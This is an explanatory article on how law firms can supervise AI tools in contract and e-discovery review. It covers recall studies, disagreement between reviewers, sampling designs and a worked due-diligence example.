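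Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a second pass after the checkers have done a first without seeing what the software decided. In the second pass, the checkers see each disagreement and may change their minds, and a log should record every change. If the sample reveals a fault and the firm corrects its instructions to the software, it needs a fresh sample to test the result.

### The Redgrave study

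In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of two ways to review 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. A document counted as relevant only if it showed compliance with certain federal rules, a violation of them or reckless disregard for them. One workflow used a generative AI tool that labelled each document according to written instructions. The other used active learning, an older method in which software learns from reviewers' decisions and keeps showing them the remaining documents most likely to be relevant. Both tools come from the legal software company Relativity. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either tool's results and judged 73 of them relevant.

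| | Generative AI | Active learning with human filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (95% interval) | 87.7% (78–94%) | 64.4% (52–75%) |
| Precision (95% interval) | 28.6% (23–35%) | 39.2% (30–48%) |
| Time spent by lawyers | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

By these figures, the AI tool selected about 224 documents in the expert's sample and found 64 of the 73 relevant ones. The older workflow selected about 120 and found 47.

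*Results Are In*, an article on Relativity's website by Keeling, one of the study's authors, presents this as a faster review that also found more. Keeling acknowledges that the AI tool would send more documents to people because it selected documents more broadly. Scaled up from the sample, its selections come to about 10,000 documents. If lawyers read those at 30 to 40 an hour, the pace of the 24-person team in the older workflow, they would need another 250 to 330 hours. The saving would still be large, but smaller than the comparison of 18 hours with 1,123 suggests.

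In October, Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and objected that the two recall figures describe different jobs. In the older workflow, junior lawyers read what the software found and rejected some of it. Nobody filtered the AI tool's selections. Giving both tools the same job changes the picture:

| Who has the final say | Recall of generative AI | Recall of active learning |
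|---|---|---|
| Junior lawyers | 59.5% | 64% |
| The software | 88% | 97.2% |

Cormack and Grossman consider the remaining differences too small to matter much in practice. The 97.2% is not a realistic option, because the older software sent reviewers 34,409 documents, about three quarters of the collection. Cormack and Grossman concede that such a review would probably cost too much.

Comparing the rows is more useful for supervision than comparing the tools, because it shows that a person who filters an agent's findings can reject good ones along with the bad. Recall fell by about 30 points with either tool once junior lawyers could reject documents it had selected. They rejected 34% of the documents the expert accepted, so no software could have raised recall above roughly two thirds while they made the final decision.

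Cormack and Grossman also point out that the AI tool offered only two usable cut-offs, a strict one and a liberal one that included documents it had labelled marginal. The tool reaches the 88% figure only with the liberal one. A firm couldn't choose a setting in between, or a higher one. When they trained an older kind of software on 2,000 of the junior lawyers' decisions, it roughly matched the AI tool at both cut-offs and let the user pick any other. They developed that method, so they have a stake in the comparison too. The dispute is also based on only one case, one review team and one set of instructions.

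### When the checkers disagree

The junior lawyers were not necessarily wrong about the documents they rejected. The expert also rejected 61% of the documents they had accepted, and the two sides agreed on only 32% of the documents that either called relevant. That is within the range of earlier studies cited by Cormack and Grossman, which found 16% to 35% agreement between professional reviewers. Even when a single expert judged the same documents twice, agreement between the two rounds was only 60% to 81% by this measure.

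Redgrave's expert also changed some answers after seeing the AI tool's reasons and quotations. These covered 151 documents that the tool had called relevant but the expert, in the blind review, had not. The expert changed ten of them to relevant. Keeling takes this as evidence that the tool can help an expert catch mistakes. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, an independent critique, observes that the blind review used to judge the tool had in that case missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%. Nobody showed the expert arguments against documents already marked relevant. Without a second expert, it is also impossible to tell whether the tool corrected the first one or only persuaded them.

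A buyer can reduce this problem by having two lawyers separately classify the same 50 contracts before the agent starts. If they can't agree on whether a ban on transferring the contract counts as a change-of-control clause, there is no agreed answer to check the agent against, and its measured recall will depend on which lawyer checks its work.

Human mistakes can also hide from a sample of the discard pile. In the Redgrave study, the active-learning software's own check sampled only the documents it had discarded, found nothing relevant and reported 100% recall. The expert's sample of the whole collection gave 64%, because the losses were in the documents that reviewers had read and rejected. ACEDS shows the effect with an invented case of five million documents:

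| What happened to the documents | Number | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accepted them | 250,000 | 450 of 500 | 225,000 |
| Reviewers rejected them | 750,000 | 200 of 500 | 300,000 |
| Nobody read them | 4,000,000 | 40 of 2,000 | 80,000 |

A lawyer who samples only the last row and trusts the reviewers on the rest divides 250,000 by 330,000 and reports recall of 76%. Sampling all three rows gives 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%. In two large US cases, one against Uber and one over insulin prices, courts have refused to accept a sample of only the unread documents. The article's author has advised the plaintiffs' lawyers in both cases, but the arithmetic is the same for either side. In a takeover, someone should also check the clauses that lawyers strike off the agent's list.

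### Figures that need their own limit

A report on 3,000 contracts might contain 20 facts about each, such as the parties, the end date and the fee for early termination. If 99.5% of those 60,000 facts are right, 300 are wrong. The errors may do little harm if they are spread evenly. But if all 300 are termination fees, one fee in ten is wrong, and a buyer relying on the report could misprice the deal even though the report is 99.5% accurate overall.

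Lonkar proves that no weighted average can rule this out and recommends a separate error limit for each critical kind of field. In financial documents these include amounts, account numbers, currencies, reporting periods and plus or minus signs. The system has to meet every limit, so a good score on supplier names can't make up for a bad one on amounts. Separate limits require more checking. Showing with 95% confidence that one field's error rate is below 1% takes 299 checks with no errors. Showing it for ten fields at once takes 528 for each field, because each additional test is another chance to pass a field wrongly.

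A reviewer also needs to see where a figure came from. Lonkar describes an evidence packet that puts the extracted value beside an image of the part of the page it came from. The packet also includes the exact characters, the row and column, any conversion the software made and the result of any arithmetic check. For example, a bank statement might show a payroll payment as "(480,000.00)", where the brackets mean money going out. If the software reports plus 480,000, a reviewer who sees only that number has no reason to object. With the image beside it, the reviewer can see that the digits are right but the sign is wrong. The account balance also fell from 2,610,250 to 2,130,250, which a payment into the account can't explain.

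Arithmetic checks can't replace the extract, because the original document may contain a mistake and two errors can cancel out. Blank fields also need care. To the takeover lawyer, an empty cell could mean either "no termination fee" or "page too faint to read", and each calls for a different response. Lonkar keeps separate labels for values that are absent, illegible, ambiguous or not applicable.

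The extract helps only if the reviewer looks at it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with reviewers that appear to have been language models, not people. When told that drafts had a 3% error rate, although the true rate was 30%, the reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and wrong figures reached the client in 22.5% of cases. Reviewers given the true rate always looked something up and let no wrong figures through. Across the experiment, whenever a reviewer opened a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure. People may behave differently, but a firm loses little by telling its lawyers the error rate it has measured instead of the one the vendor advertises.

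### Evidence from legal work

Few studies have directly measured how lawyers check an AI's contract review, and some of the closest evidence comes from companies with a product to sell. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), who worked at the contract-software company Robin AI and at Amazon's cloud business, asked four lawyers how they check an answer about a contract. The lawyers said they check each claim against the text and then look for anything the answer left out. One looks for omissions by searching the contract for keywords.

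Researchers built a tool that splits an answer into separate claims, and had legal experts check answers to 150 questions with and without it. With the tool, agreement on whether an answer was correct rose from 77% to 88%, while agreement on whether it was relevant and complete stayed at just over half. Splitting up an answer evidently helps lawyers agree on facts, but they still differ about what an answer should include.

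They then let a model score the answers and clear the highest-scoring ones without a lawyer. They estimate this would cut review time by up to 50% on the company's own contracts and 30% on public ones. However, the model could also clear a good many incomplete answers, because its relevance scores correlated only weakly with the lawyers' (0.37 and 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match).

Outside contract work, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who checked whether court files met the requirements for a judgment against someone who had not responded. With an AI assistant, their accuracy rose by 6.0% and the time per requirement fell by more than 25%. These gains are more believable because they are modest, but a court file with a fixed list of requirements is easier to check than 3,000 contracts in different styles.

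A buyer that can't send confidential contracts to an outside company may run a smaller model on its own computers. In *Breaking Bureaucracy*, Baratov, van Stein and Verberne (2026) tested ten such models on whether each of 123 contracts supported, contradicted or didn't mention each of 17 statements. The best model was right 81.2% of the time in the main test, compared with 86.9% for an older model trained on labelled contracts. For most of the ten, including the most accurate, the probabilities the model assigned to its answers didn't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. A buyer that used those probabilities to decide which contracts a lawyer reads could easily pick the wrong ones, so it would depend more on having a lawyer check random samples.

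### The takeover from first batch to price

The lawyers start by reading a random 100 of the 3,000 contracts before they see the agent's answers. They find 12 with a change-of-control clause. The agent found eight of these and missed four, all under "assignment". A misreading that affects 4% of contracts has a 98% chance of showing up in a batch of 100, but one that affects only 15 of the 3,000 has about a 39% chance, so a first batch without errors would not have ruled out rarer misreadings.

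The lead lawyer rewrites the instruction and tries it on a fresh 100 documents. The agent finds all 11 clauses that the lawyers find. This is encouraging, but it is also compatible with an agent that misses nearly a quarter of such clauses. The lawyers let the full run begin because they will test its results again later.

The software divides what happens next between live alerts and later checks:

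| Event | When a person deals with it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous wording that recurs in many contracts | At once, while the agent reads other contracts | One ruling settles them all |
| Unreadable file, or large customer with no contract | At once | The seller needs time to reply |
| Possible legal advice among the files | Before anyone copies or shares it | Nobody can undo the disclosure |
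| Sudden change in the share of contracts with a clause | At once, and the agent pauses | The agent may be misreading an instruction |
| Clause on the agent's list | Before the price talks | Nobody has acted on it yet |
| Contract passed as harmless | Before the price talks: all large contracts, a sample of the rest | Reading all of them would defeat the purpose |

The alert about a sudden change works because the first batches establish an expected rate. If the agent found clauses in about 12% of those contracts, it should find them in around 24 of the next 200. If it finds them in only five, it may have started to misread something, or it may have reached a run of similar leases. A lawyer can find out which by opening a few of the contracts.

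During the run, the lead lawyer receives four alerts. The first concerns a sentence in the target's standard terms that appears in 140 contracts, and the lawyer's decision on it applies to them all. The second, from the fixed rule on unreadable files, lists 40 scans. The third lists three large customers whose contracts are missing, and the seller takes nine days to find the documents. The fourth concerns a memo from the target's lawyers that someone uploaded by mistake. The software keeps the memo out of a summary meant for the banks financing the deal.

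When the agent finishes, it has listed 380 contracts and passed 2,580. The lawyers check each listed clause against its extract and confirm 345. A colleague rereads the 35 they rejected, because a mistaken rejection would be as serious as a mistake by the agent.

The agent passed 2,580 contracts, including 110 of the target's 150 largest. The lawyers read all 110 in full, as the cost rule suggests, and find a change-of-control clause in a contract worth €3 million a year. A random sample of 300 from the 2,580 would have had a 12% chance of including that contract.

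The lawyers read a random 300 of the remaining 2,470 contracts and find two missed clauses. That suggests about 16 in the whole group, though anything from two to 59 is plausible. Both clauses are in amendments that the target had filed separately from the contract, which is more useful to know than the estimate. The software finds 220 more contracts with separate amendments, and the lawyers read them and find nine more missed clauses.

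That leaves 1,950 contracts. A fresh sample of 300 contains no missed clauses, so probably fewer than 20 missed clauses remain, none of them in a large contract. If each remaining contract brings in at most €60,000 a year, these clauses put at most about €1.2 million of annual revenue at risk. The buyer can allow for this in the price, or ask the seller to promise that there are no others and to pay if there are.

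If a full reading takes 20 minutes, checking an amendment ten and checking a listed clause five, the lawyers have spent about 390 hours, compared with 1,000 for reading all 3,000 contracts. Just over half of the 390 hours went on reading two samples of 300 contracts each, which turned up only two clauses directly. Without the samples, nobody would have thought to look at the amendments, though a manager looking for savings would probably cut the samples first.
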